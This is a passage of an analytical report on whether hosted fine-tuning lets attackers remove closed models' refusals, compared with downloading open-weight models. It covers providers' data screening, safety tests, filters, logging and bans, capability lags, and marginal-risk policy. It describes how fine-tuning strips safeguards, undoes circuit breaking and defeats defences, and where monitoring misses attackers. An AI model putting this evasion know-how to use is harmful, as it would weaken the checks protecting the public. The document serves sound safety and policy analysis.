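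The cybersecurity results isolate the value of skill training better because gpt-oss never refused the test tasks. The team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Its score on harder, professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a sequence of steps, every model tested scored 0% unless it received hints. Supervised fine-tuning and methods for choosing among several attempts added at most four percentage points. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

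According to OpenAI, its safety advisory group concluded from this testing that the model did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either field. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result. METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not attempt a full assessment of the model's capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

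The study supports the distinction between willingness and skill. Removing refusals took little effort, but teaching skills was so hard that, unexpectedly, almost unlimited control over training gained little beyond what removing refusals and adding a browser had already achieved. On that evidence, the powers that providers withhold were worth less to an attacker in 2025 than the number of them suggests.

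One model is too little evidence to treat that as a general rule. Gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, so it had less room to improve than a less trained model would have had. Wallace and colleagues add that their specialist datasets were fairly small and their software tools basic, and that further pretraining on biology might have achieved more. An attacker with better data might therefore get more out of the same control over training.

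### Leaving the knowledge out

If adding knowledge is so much harder than removing refusals, a developer can benefit from never teaching a model dangerous knowledge in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they used a second model at a later stage of training to restore some harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

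The filtered models had much less knowledge of the hazardous topics but did as well as the others on unrelated tests. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore that knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous material.

Filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data protects against both hosted fine-tuning and fine-tuning by someone who has the weights. Either way, the user starts with a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge and must supply it. This is harder for the hosted customer, who has to get a very large amount of hazardous text through the provider's limits and checks. Casper and colleagues point out that filtering does not strengthen the model's refusals. If those were removed, the model would still comply with harmful requests, but it would have less hazardous knowledge to provide.

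Running thousands of training steps is cheap. The longest attacks by O'Brien's team took about 17 hours on two processors. Casper and colleagues warn that an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to run thousands of steps, and say it is unclear whether finding the training data would be a serious obstacle. Safeguards added after pretraining are less resistant to further training. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands of examples, but in tests by other researchers the best have lasted only several hundred steps.

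Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. When a dataset is halved, most of the facts in the removed half may still appear elsewhere in the training data.

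An attacker can also put the missing knowledge into the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tried. They note that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model's help. That is a fair point about a single fact, but less so about a long project, where much of the difficulty is knowing what to look for.

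Despite these weaknesses, the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al.) describes careful curation and filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

### Fine control over open-weight models, as a service

Hosted training of open-weight models, such as Crusoe's service, falls between the table's two columns. The provider has no secret weights to protect, so it could offer control down to the loss function and individual training steps. OpenAI and Google have reason to withhold that level of control.

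A service that gave customers fine control over training and let them download the weights would change little for small models, since an attacker can rent a processor and do the same work, but it could matter for the largest ones. The Safety Gap Toolkit can remove safeguards from models with up to roughly 300 billion weights on a machine with eight H100 processors. Dombrowski and colleagues could not apply refusal ablation to the 405-billion-weight Llama model with the hardware they had, and some open-weight models are now several times larger. The shortage of hardware and engineering skill is a modest barrier to modifying such models. A service that supplied both, along with fine control, would make it easier to add skills as well as remove refusals. The company could inspect the data and stop the job during training, but it would lose that power once the customer had downloaded the weights.

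## Control over use: screening, monitoring and revocation after training

Limits on training settings do little to protect a model's refusals, but a provider has other ways to stop an attacker because the fine-tuned model stays on its servers. It can turn the customer away, reject the training data, refuse to deploy the finished model, filter prompts and answers, keep logs, ban the account and delete the model. Nobody can impose these controls on someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware. The protection depends on which controls providers apply to fine-tuned models, and their public documentation is often vague about that.

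### Accounts and training data

Customers of a hosted service need an account, so the provider can check who they are before any training starts. Casper and colleagues list "know your customer" checks, in which a company verifies its customers' identities, among the things that API access makes possible. Some account checks are automatic. Kokes (2026), in *GPT-4.1 deployment blocked by fraud protection*, asked Microsoft about a refused deployment, and a moderator replied that a fraud check can block a subscription's requests before any model exists. That check looks for fraud, so an established customer with dangerous plans could presumably pass it. A developer can also ask people to register before they download open weights, but anyone who has registered can pass a copy to someone who hasn't.

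The provider can next inspect the training data. Murphy and colleagues reported that, in their 2025 tests, OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock screened customers' data for harmful content, while Google's Vertex AI did not. The team fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using various companies' models.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, describes its screening in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Microsoft automatically checks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and charges nothing. Microsoft stores only the final verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. None of the four categories is specifically about hacking or chemical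 and biological weapons, though the violence category may cover some of that material.

Customers cannot change these thresholds, even if Microsoft has let them relax its other filters. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked for an exception for one such customer. The check had flagged some of the customer's training data as violent, but the customer needed those examples to build a classifier. Training a model to detect violent text requires violent examples, and a check based only on the text cannot separate this use from a harmful one.

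OpenAI's customers have complained about false alarms too. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on the company's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected jobs for two models because of an "unsafe training file", and insists that the data were clean. The forum lists similar complaints from August to October 2025. A customer's description of the data proves little, but any screen will produce some false alarms.

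It is harder to tell whether Google still leaves training data unscreened. Google Cloud's tuning guide lists the customer's steps as naming the model, choosing settings, uploading a dataset and starting the job. None of these involves a review of the data, but Google could check it without the customer seeing. Murphy and colleagues add that Google's separate Gemini API behaves quite differently on safety, so their finding about Vertex AI may not hold there.

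With downloaded weights, the developer never sees the training data at all.

### Why most flagged jobs may be innocent

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that customers submit 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious. The screen catches 95% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 95 malicious jobs and 999 harmless ones, and the malicious share of the flagged jobs is

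$$\frac{0.95 \times 100}{0.95 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 99{,}900} = \frac{95}{1{,}094} \approx 9\%.$$

If only ten of the 100,000 jobs were malicious, the share would fall below 1%.

A provider that banned every flagged customer would lose more than ten honest customers for each attacker it banned. It would do better to review the flagged jobs more closely, since reviewing 1,094 jobs is far easier than reviewing 100,000. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would flag 90 malicious jobs and 10 harmless ones among those 1,094, so 90% of the jobs flagged twice would be malicious. Real checks are unlikely to be that independent, because they will often misclassify the same data.

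The assumed 95% is also generous. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI auditing agent that investigates fine-tuning jobs for signs of an attack. In its best configuration, the agent detected 56.2% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless jobs. With the illustrative numbers above, it would catch 56 of the 100 malicious jobs, and only about 5% of the jobs it flagged would be malicious.

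The agent is still useful because it detected some attacks that dataset screening and safety tests missed. It was less successful with harmless fine-tuning that accidentally weakens a model's safety slightly. Its detection rate also depends on the attacks in the researchers' collection, and real attackers may use a different mix.

### Tests of the finished model

Screening the training data can't prevent every loss of refusals, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Testing the model after training can reveal this damage.

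OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm, sexual content involving minors and "illicit" advice (how to commit illegal acts). Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many of the model's answers fail. The customer then learns which categories the model failed and can retrain it. Microsoft runs a similar test by simulating a conversation with the model, using the same four categories as for the training data.

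Amazon Web Services mentions its automated tests only in passing, in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It warns customers that it may bill them for a failed job if the tests find that the model's responses conflict with the model developer's terms. Google Cloud offers an optional evaluation after tuning. The customer chooses what to measure, and Google's sample code measures fluency.

A model can pass a safety test and still answer harmful requests that the test doesn't contain. Researchers have defeated both dataset screening and safety tests in published work. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* claims that the company's fine-tuning technique preserves the model's low risk of harmful outputs. This may well be true for ordinary customers, but it is hard to accept without qualification given that research, and Murphy's team removed that model's refusals on the same service.

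Providers can also change their tests at any time, and can tighten a test for all new jobs at once. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer describes retraining GPT-4.1 mini on an old dataset with the same settings, but the new model failed tests that the earlier one had passed. The stricter result was probably a mistake, since a reply explained that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop it happening again. The developer of an open-weight model can test the weights thoroughly before publishing them, but cannot block the versions that other people later make.

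### Which filters run on fine-tuned endpoints

A customer's fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but it doesn't change external filters. These filters could be the biggest advantage of keeping a model on the provider's servers, but only if they run on the fine-tuned model and cover the harm in question.

OpenAI has not made clear whether its classifiers for live requests check what a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 writes. In an earlier version of *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, OpenAI wrote that it runs safety checks on its models, "including all fine-tuned models". The guide linked that statement to the tests of finished models, so it may not refer to filters on live requests. OpenAI described the classifiers under a heading about GPT-5 and later models, but GPT-4.1, which customers can fine-tune, is older. In a later version of the guide, OpenAI dropped the phrase about fine-tuned models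 and referred readers to its fine-tuning guide instead.

AWS told customers on a web page that it may run classifiers on prompts and answers, and that this may include models fine-tuned on Bedrock. A newer version of the page, on AWS's European site, does not mention fine-tuned models.

On Azure, filters check both prompts and answers by default, and a request that exceeds a threshold returns an error. The filters cover categories such as violence, self-harm and attempts to manipulate the model through its prompt. But Microsoft's *Default safety policies* says that customers can configure all of the filters. Ayala's organisation had approval to change its filters and could apply the changes when it deployed a model. This suggests that Azure's filters run on fine-tuned models and that some customers can weaken them.

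Google gives customers even more control. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but customers can switch them on and set the thresholds. Filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information are always on. The optional filters can help an honest business avoid some embarrassing answers, but a customer who wants harmful answers can leave them off. Google says all these filters apply to its Gemini text models, and the always-on ones probably cover tuned versions too.

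| Provider | Training data | Finished model | Prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Screened in the 2025 tests | Mandatory test in 13 categories | Classifiers documented for GPT-5 and later; unclear for fine-tuned older models |
| Microsoft | Mandatory check in four categories | Mandatory test in the same four categories | Filters on by default; customers can configure them |
| AWS | Screened in the 2025 tests | Automated tests can fail a job | Classifiers that "may include" fine-tuned models, in an older version of its rules |
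| Google Cloud | Unscreened in the 2025 tests; no visible step now | Optional evaluation | A few fixed filters; most others off by default |

The 2025 attacks provide some indirect evidence about filters. Murphy and colleagues scored the answers that the services returned, and the most effective attack brought the fully tested models' scores close to the maximum, so any filters on those endpoints must have let most of the harmful answers through. OpenAI and others have since strengthened their monitoring, but much of what they document concerns newer models than those tested.

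Casper and colleagues note that a filter shipped with open weights can still be valuable, presumably because honest users will keep it switched on.

### Logs and the chance of detection

A provider that doesn't block a harmful request may still notice it, and an attacker who makes many requests gives it many chances. Suppose the provider notices each harmful query with probability $q$, independently of the others. The probability that all $n$ queries go unnoticed is then

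$$P(\text{unnoticed}) = (1-q)^n.$$

For example, if $q = 1\%$, an attacker has about a 37% chance of remaining unnoticed after 100 queries, but only about a 0.7% chance after 500. With a downloaded model on private hardware, the chance stays at 100% however many queries the attacker makes. Even weak monitoring could therefore seriously hinder a long project, but someone who needs only a few answers would probably get them.

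Assuming that detections are independent makes monitoring look more effective than it is. An attacker's queries tend to resemble each other, so a filter that misses the first may miss the rest. Suppose the provider detects 2% of queries from half of all attackers and none from the other half. The average is still 1%, but about 50% of attackers now make 500 queries undetected, compared with 0.7% before. The average detection rate per query is therefore a poor guide to how many attackers a provider will catch, which also depends on how much the rate varies between attackers.

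Providers' logging varies by model. The August 2025 rules in Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* allowed Google to log a customer's prompts for up to 30 days if a classifier found suspicious activity. Customers who paid by invoice were exempt, and others could apply to opt out. Google Cloud has since introduced stricter rules for models it designates "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. For these models, it runs automated investigations on logged prompts and answers, and customers may be unable to opt out.

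AWS has also moved toward more monitoring. It used to promise that it didn't store prompts or answers and that no person would review them. Under the newer rules on its European site, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. Some customers are exempt until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic. It exempts gpt-oss from this rule, which makes some sense because anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring could run gpt-oss elsewhere. Claude 3 Haiku, the Anthropic model that Murphy's team fine-tuned on Bedrock, is not on the list of models with special rules.

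The company that developed a model may not be the one that monitors its use. AWS's *Data protection* states that model developers have no access to the accounts in which Bedrock runs their models. AWS may share statistics from its classifiers with them, but not prompts or answers. Anthropic probably knows more than AWS about how Claude could be misused, but it can't read what a Bedrock customer asks a fine-tuned Claude model.

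### From a warning to a ban

Stopping an attack can take time even after the provider notices it. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model, but an attacker could do a lot in that time. OpenAI can also act sooner by holding back an answer while it runs extra checks, and not sending it if the checks fail.

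OpenAI can block individual users as well as whole organisations. Businesses that build on its models can attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each of their users, to every request. If a user clearly breaks the rules, OpenAI can block that identifier without affecting the business's other users. It currently does this for risky biological or chemical activity. But identifiers are optional and the business assigns them, so they only help if the business is honest. If the business itself is the attacker, OpenAI would have to ban the whole organisation.

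AWS and Google can also suspend a customer's access to a model or to the whole service. AWS first asks the customer for information by email, and may suspend an account whose owner doesn't reply. Suspension is a severe penalty for someone who depends on the service for ordinary business, but much less so for someone who opened an account for a single attack, unless the provider can recognise them when they come back.

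Public accounts of these systems contain little evidence about real attackers. They come from customers who complained about rejected jobs and describe their data as harmless, and from researchers who got past the screens while testing them. These accounts don't show how many malicious jobs providers catch or miss. Providers could publish much better evidence, such as how many jobs they reject, how many of those they later judge malicious, and how many stripped models they discover only after deployment.

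### What a provider can take back

Banning a customer also takes away the fine-tuned model, because only the provider has the weights. The attacker keeps the training data and any answers the model has already given, and can try again elsewhere. Even without a ban, OpenAI's fine-tuned models run only until it retires their base models, and Microsoft plans to retire its deployments of fine-tuned GPT-4o on 31 March 2027. These retirements are commercial decisions, but they will also remove variants stripped of their safeguards, including any that nobody detected.

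Developers who release a model's weights can't screen, monitor or revoke its use on other people's hardware. Casper and colleagues concede that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop hosting it, especially if it is one of the largest models, which few people have the hardware to run. But ending hosting doesn't reliably stop people who already have a copy from using it. Thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

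The power to revoke access is of little use if the provider never notices the attack. Within a single service, though, an attacker has to get past every control, so the controls together miss no more attacks than the best of them would alone. If the data screen misses 40% of attacks and the answer filter misses 30%, no more than 30% can get past both, however much their mistakes overlap. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, call this layering "defence-in-depth" and recommend it because every individual safeguard has flaws. They also caution that there is little evidence of how well safeguards work in the real world.

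Attackers can choose between services, however. Strict screening at OpenAI doesn't stop them from using a competitor that doesn't screen training data, as Vertex AI did not in the 2025 tests. They can also choose between models at the same provider, and may prefer an older one with lighter monitoring. How much they lose by using an older model depends on how capable the models available for fine-tuning are. Protection therefore depends on the weakest service that offers a sufficiently capable model.

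The ability to revoke access is still useful when monitoring is poor, because the provider can improve its monitoring later. If OpenAI learned of a new attack, it could add a filter to every fine-tuned model on its servers, including those whose safeguards customers had removed months before. No developer can do that for open weights. This advantage is largest for misuse that takes time, such as a long research project or a fraud with many victims, since a late intervention can still prevent part of the damage. It is smallest when the attacker needs only one answer, because the provider can't take that answer back.

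## How capable the fine-tunable models are

An attacker using hosted fine-tuning can remove safeguards only from the models that a provider lets customers fine-tune, and these are rarely the provider's best. This limits the harm, because an older model fails more often even when it no longer refuses requests, and failures compound over a long task. If a model gets each step of a ten-step plan right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole plan about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the plan about 60% of the time.

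The attacker can also download an open-weight model and strip that instead. Let $A_h$ be the ability of the strongest model that customers can train through a hosted service, and $A_o$ the ability of the strongest open-weight model. Someone who can use either will choose the more capable one, so hosted fine-tuning raises the capability they reach by

$$\max(0,\; A_h - A_o).$$

If the open-weight model is stronger, this is zero, however cheap and reliable the attack on the closed model may be.

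### What customers can train at each provider

The newest models OpenAI offered for self-serve fine-tuning were from April 2025. When the company announced in May 2026 that it was closing the service, a developer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that supervised fine-tuning was available only for the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini.

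OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and to inactive ones on 2 July, and will stop accepting jobs on 6 January 2027. It plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January, along with the models customers have fine-tuned from them. A version of GPT-4.1 trained in the first days of January will therefore be available for little more than a week. OpenAI sometimes lets developers arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but it is unclear whether this applies to fine-tuned versions.

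OpenAI has probably shut down some of its tunable models already. GPT-4.1 nano was among the models due to shut down on October 23, along with their fine-tuned versions, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). O4-mini also had a shutdown date in 2026, and by mid-November OpenAI no longer listed it among the models awaiting shutdown.

OpenAI told customers that better models had reduced the need for fine-tuning. In an email quoted by the software company Tessl, it described models such as GPT-5.5 as "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". Whatever the motive, the best model an attacker could fine-tune at OpenAI fell further behind the company's newest models with each release.

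Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its own schedule. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), davevoutila of Microsoft promised existing customers that they could keep training those two models until at least the end of September 2026. By then, Microsoft would have been the only company offering that training for several months. Training of GPT-4.1 was to end when Microsoft retired the base model, but customers could run their trained versions for another year. In June, Microsoft gave 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for the GPT-4.1 family. If it kept to that date, versions trained on its servers beforehand could run until October 2027, nine months after OpenAI shuts down the ones it hosts.

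In May 2026, Microsoft also announced "gated" general availability of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, a newer model released in August 2025. "Gated" presumably means that customers need approval. Murphy and colleagues did not test GPT-5, and their attacks relied on supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether an approved customer could remove the model's refusals.

Google offers the most recent fine-tunable model. In December 2025, Google Cloud customers could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the larger and more capable Pro line, and several smaller models. By April 2026, 2.5 Pro was nearing shutdown, and a customer who relied on it asked on Google's forum what would replace it (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). The replacements have all come from the cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite lines. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise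 Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. The notes, which run to 23 November, mention no tuning for any Gemini 4 model.

Customers can no longer train any Anthropic model on Bedrock. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude models. Even then, Claude 3 Haiku was Anthropic's most compact model, and AWS offered fine-tuning only in one western US region. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS gave the model "Legacy" status in that region on 10 March 2026, which ruled out new fine-tuning jobs, and withdrew it there on 10 September.

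AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku in June, but no newer Claude model. The Llama models on that list have since become Legacy models or disappeared, which leaves Amazon's own Nova models for anyone who wants to fine-tune a text model. Bedrock's customers therefore cannot buy a fine-tuning service equivalent to the one attacked in *Trojan-Speak*, which compared its results with a helpful-only Claude Haiku 4.5.

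Because of these retirements, by mid-January 2027 at least seven of the nine models that Murphy's team attacked in 2025 will no longer be available on the services the team used, except for any fine-tuned copies that Microsoft still runs.

### Months behind the best closed model

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by about four months. In other words, the best open-weight model is roughly as capable as the best closed model was four months earlier. Fine-tunable closed models fit on the same scale. If $T$ is today's date, $r$ is the model's release date and $s$ is how far it trailed the best closed model on the day of its release, then its lag is

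$$\text{lag} = (T - r) + s.$$

A model that was the best in the world on release has $s = 0$. A smaller, cheaper model released on the same day has a larger $s$, because it only matches what the best models could do some time earlier. A model's lag is therefore at least the time since its release.

The table applies this as of 23 November 2026. Candidates for the best closed model include Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which both became available on Google Cloud that month, and GPT-6.2, which OpenAI's *Changelog* links to as the company's latest model. These providers list none of them for customer training.

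| Way of getting a model | Strongest model | Who can use this route | Months behind the best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service, without training | GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.2 | Customers | 0 |
| Hosted fine-tuning at Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Customers | At least 2.7 |
| Download | Best open-weight model | Anyone | About 4 |
| Hosted fine-tuning at Microsoft | GPT-5, by reinforcement learning | Approved customers, as of May 2026 | At least 15.5 |
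| Hosted fine-tuning at OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | At least 19 |

An attacker who wants the most capable model without safeguards now has no reason to fine-tune one of OpenAI's. The best open-weight models are nearly a year ahead of GPT-5 and even further ahead of GPT-4.1. Even if open-weight models lagged the best closed models by three times as long as Epoch AI estimates, the best of them would still be ahead of both.

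Gemini 3.8 Flash is a much closer case. Google released it on 2 September, 82 days before the table's date, and a four-month lag is about 122 days. Hosted fine-tuning therefore offers the stronger model only if 3.8 Flash was less than about 40 days behind the best closed model at release.

Some evidence suggests it was. 3.8 Flash was the newest general-purpose Gemini model on Google Cloud until Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October. Google also made it the default model for CodeMender, its agent for finding and fixing security flaws, and kept it as the default after adding support for Gemini 4. But a default model has to be affordable as well as capable. Google calls Argon and Carbon its frontier models, but it helps users of 3.8 Flash migrate to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which it describes as built for speed and efficiency. Other companies were also selling larger models in September.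 The shortfall seems more likely than not to exceed 40 days, which would put the best open-weight model slightly ahead.

On 31 December 2026, 3.8 Flash will be 120 days old. If open-weight models still trail the frontier by the estimated four months, it will be ahead of the best of them only if it was less than two days behind the frontier on release. So unless Google opens a newer model to training in December, an attacker at the end of 2026 should be able to download a model at least as capable as any available through hosted fine-tuning.

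That condition may not hold, because the estimate was six months old by November. Open-weight releases are irregular, and the lag shrinks when a strong model comes out and grows until the next one. If the lag were now six months, 3.8 Flash could have been more than three months behind the frontier on release and still be the better model today. The safest reading is that Google's service and the best open-weight models offer roughly similar general capability, with the open-weight models probably ahead.

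General capability is also only a rough guide to particular harms. Google offers a version of 3.8 Flash with extra training for cybersecurity, but only to customers on an approved list. This suggests that Google thinks the model's cybersecurity skills, at least after that training, are strong enough to need controls. A customer who removed the safeguards from the ordinary version wouldn't get the extra training, though they might get some of the same skills. An open-weight model with the same overall score could be better or worse at cybersecurity, depending on what its developer trained it to do.

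Reinforcement learning could make a hosted model more capable as well as change its behaviour. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a service that can improve how Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite reason on a customer's own tasks. Customers can also start from a model they have already trained with supervised fine-tuning. But in OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss, reinforcement learning added little to the gains from removing refusals and adding a browser. Anyone with downloaded weights can also use reinforcement learning, so it doesn't clearly favour the hosted route.

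### Attackers who can't run the largest models

The strongest open-weight models need a lot of hardware, so an attacker who downloads one may not be able to run it. The comparison so far leaves out this limit. Kimi K3, for example, has about 24 times as many weights as the larger gpt-oss model. If stored as compactly as gpt-oss, those weights would take up roughly 1.5 terabytes, and just holding them would require about twenty 80 GB processors.

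An attacker with one such processor has to use a much smaller model. Gpt-oss fits, but its general ability is similar to that of o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It is therefore at least 19 months behind the best closed model, about as far behind as GPT-4.1. Newer small models have probably narrowed that gap, but they would have to improve a great deal to match the best open-weight models. Gemini 3.8 Flash is very likely the most capable model available to this attacker, and Google supplies the hardware.

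Renting processors reduces this advantage. At Zhan and colleagues' rate of $6.50 an hour per processor, twenty would cost $130 an hour. A funded group could easily pay that for a few days, though it would also need someone who knew how to run a model across several machines. The hardware requirement mostly affects people acting alone, who may also have the most trouble getting past refusals in other ways.

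In July 2026 it was still unclear whether stripping the safeguards from a model as large as Kimi K3 would work. There is similar doubt about hosted models, because the newest Google model in the 2025 tests was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every model in those tests was vulnerable to at least one attack, which is a good reason to expect that Gemini 3.8 Flash is too, but Google may have changed its screening or refusal training since then.

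### What would reverse the answer

Google could reverse it by letting customers fine-tune a Gemini 4 model soon after release. If customers had been able to fine-tune Gemini 4 Carbon in late November, they would have had a model that was less than a month old and that Google considers its frontier. That model would have been up to three and a half months ahead of the best open-weight model.

The delay between a model's release and the start of fine-tuning uses up much of that advantage. Customers waited 79 days after the release of Gemini 3.8 Flash for supervised fine-tuning. With an open-weight lag of 122 days, even a model that led the world on release would stay ahead of the best open-weight model for only about six weeks after such a wait. If Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which became generally available on 12 November, followed the same timetable, customers could train it from 30 January 2027.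 Google opened a preview of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash sooner, 34 days after release, and the same wait would leave a leading model ahead for almost three months. A provider that released models often and opened each one that quickly could keep its fine-tunable models ahead of open-weight ones almost continuously.

The answer would also change if open-weight models fell further behind. If the developers of the strongest ones stopped publishing their weights, the lag behind closed models would grow by a month every month. Gemini 3.8 Flash, or its replacement, would soon be stronger than the best downloadable model. GPT-5 would take much longer to become useful to an attacker again, because the lag would first have to exceed 15 months.

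Restricted fine-tuning programmes, which the public lists don't show, could reverse the comparison with open-weight models. Microsoft opened GPT-5 fine-tuning to selected customers although OpenAI's self-serve service had never included it, and a provider could do the same with a much newer model. The strongest model whose safeguards could be removed would then be far more capable than any open-weight model, but an attacker would have to pass the provider's checks or take over the account of a customer who had.

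## The use of these results in marginal-risk arguments

Both supporters and critics of open release have used the finding that customers can remove a closed model's refusals. Their arguments usually depend on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do. If an attacker can already get a helpful-only model through a hosted service, publishing the weights of a similar model may seem to add little risk. How much it adds depends on what the attacker can do with the hosted model and on whether a hosted service is the right baseline.

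### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to estimate the marginal risk of open-weight models for one kind of misuse at a time. One of their examples is automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses a model to find exploitable flaws in software.

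1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to groups backed by a state.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Skilled attackers already automate much of this work, for instance with fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations protect their systems in layers, and some pay outsiders who report flaws.
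4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with one.
5. Ask how easily new defences could offset any added risk. Defenders can run the same models on their own software and fix the flaws first.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and that they will invest in using them.

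Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Tools for making such images already existed, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. But people can fine-tune open-weight image models to depict a particular person, many of these models run on a phone or laptop, and once someone shares a fine-tuned version, others can use it without any expertise.

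They also graded seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They say this doesn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show that open-weight models add risk. But the framework doesn't specify who has to supply the missing evidence, so a developer can read an incomplete analysis as showing no added risk, while a cautious regulator can read it as failing to show safety.

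Kapoor and colleagues cite the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo twice. In discussing how customisable open-weight models are, they write that users can fine-tune away such a model's safeguards, but that similar problems arise when customers can fine-tune a closed model. In step 4, they use the attack as an example of why an analyst comparing open release with a closed release of the same model should not assume that the closed release would be safe. They treat the attack as a reason to examine the closed alternative as critically as the open one, and do not infer from it that open release is harmless.

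The framework has limits, most of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, it covers only threats that someone has already identified, and they leave out scenarios in which AI systems take over. Its conclusions also go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks, so an analyst repeating step 4 today would have more evidence to consider than in early 2024.

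### The US government's three conditions

Marginal risk entered US policy through *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce. An executive order of October 2023 had called for the report. Many of the 332 public comments NTIA received, including Meta's, asked for a marginal-risk approach.

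For NTIA, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is greater for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones.
2. It is greater for large general-purpose models with dangerous capabilities than for other technologies, such as search engines, or for smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future open-weight releases, over and above what existing ones already make possible.

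The attacks on closed models bear on the first condition. A risk that arises equally from open and closed models isn't marginal, so if customers could remove a closed model's safeguards as easily as an open model's, and use the resulting model as freely, the danger of models without safeguards wouldn't count as a marginal risk.

NTIA twice cites the attack on GPT-4 by Zhan and colleagues, each time conceding that technically skilled users can get around a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Each time it then argues that closed and open-weight models still differ. A provider can screen customers' fine-tuning data and add safety examples to it, and NTIA says these measures don't work reliably once the weights are public.

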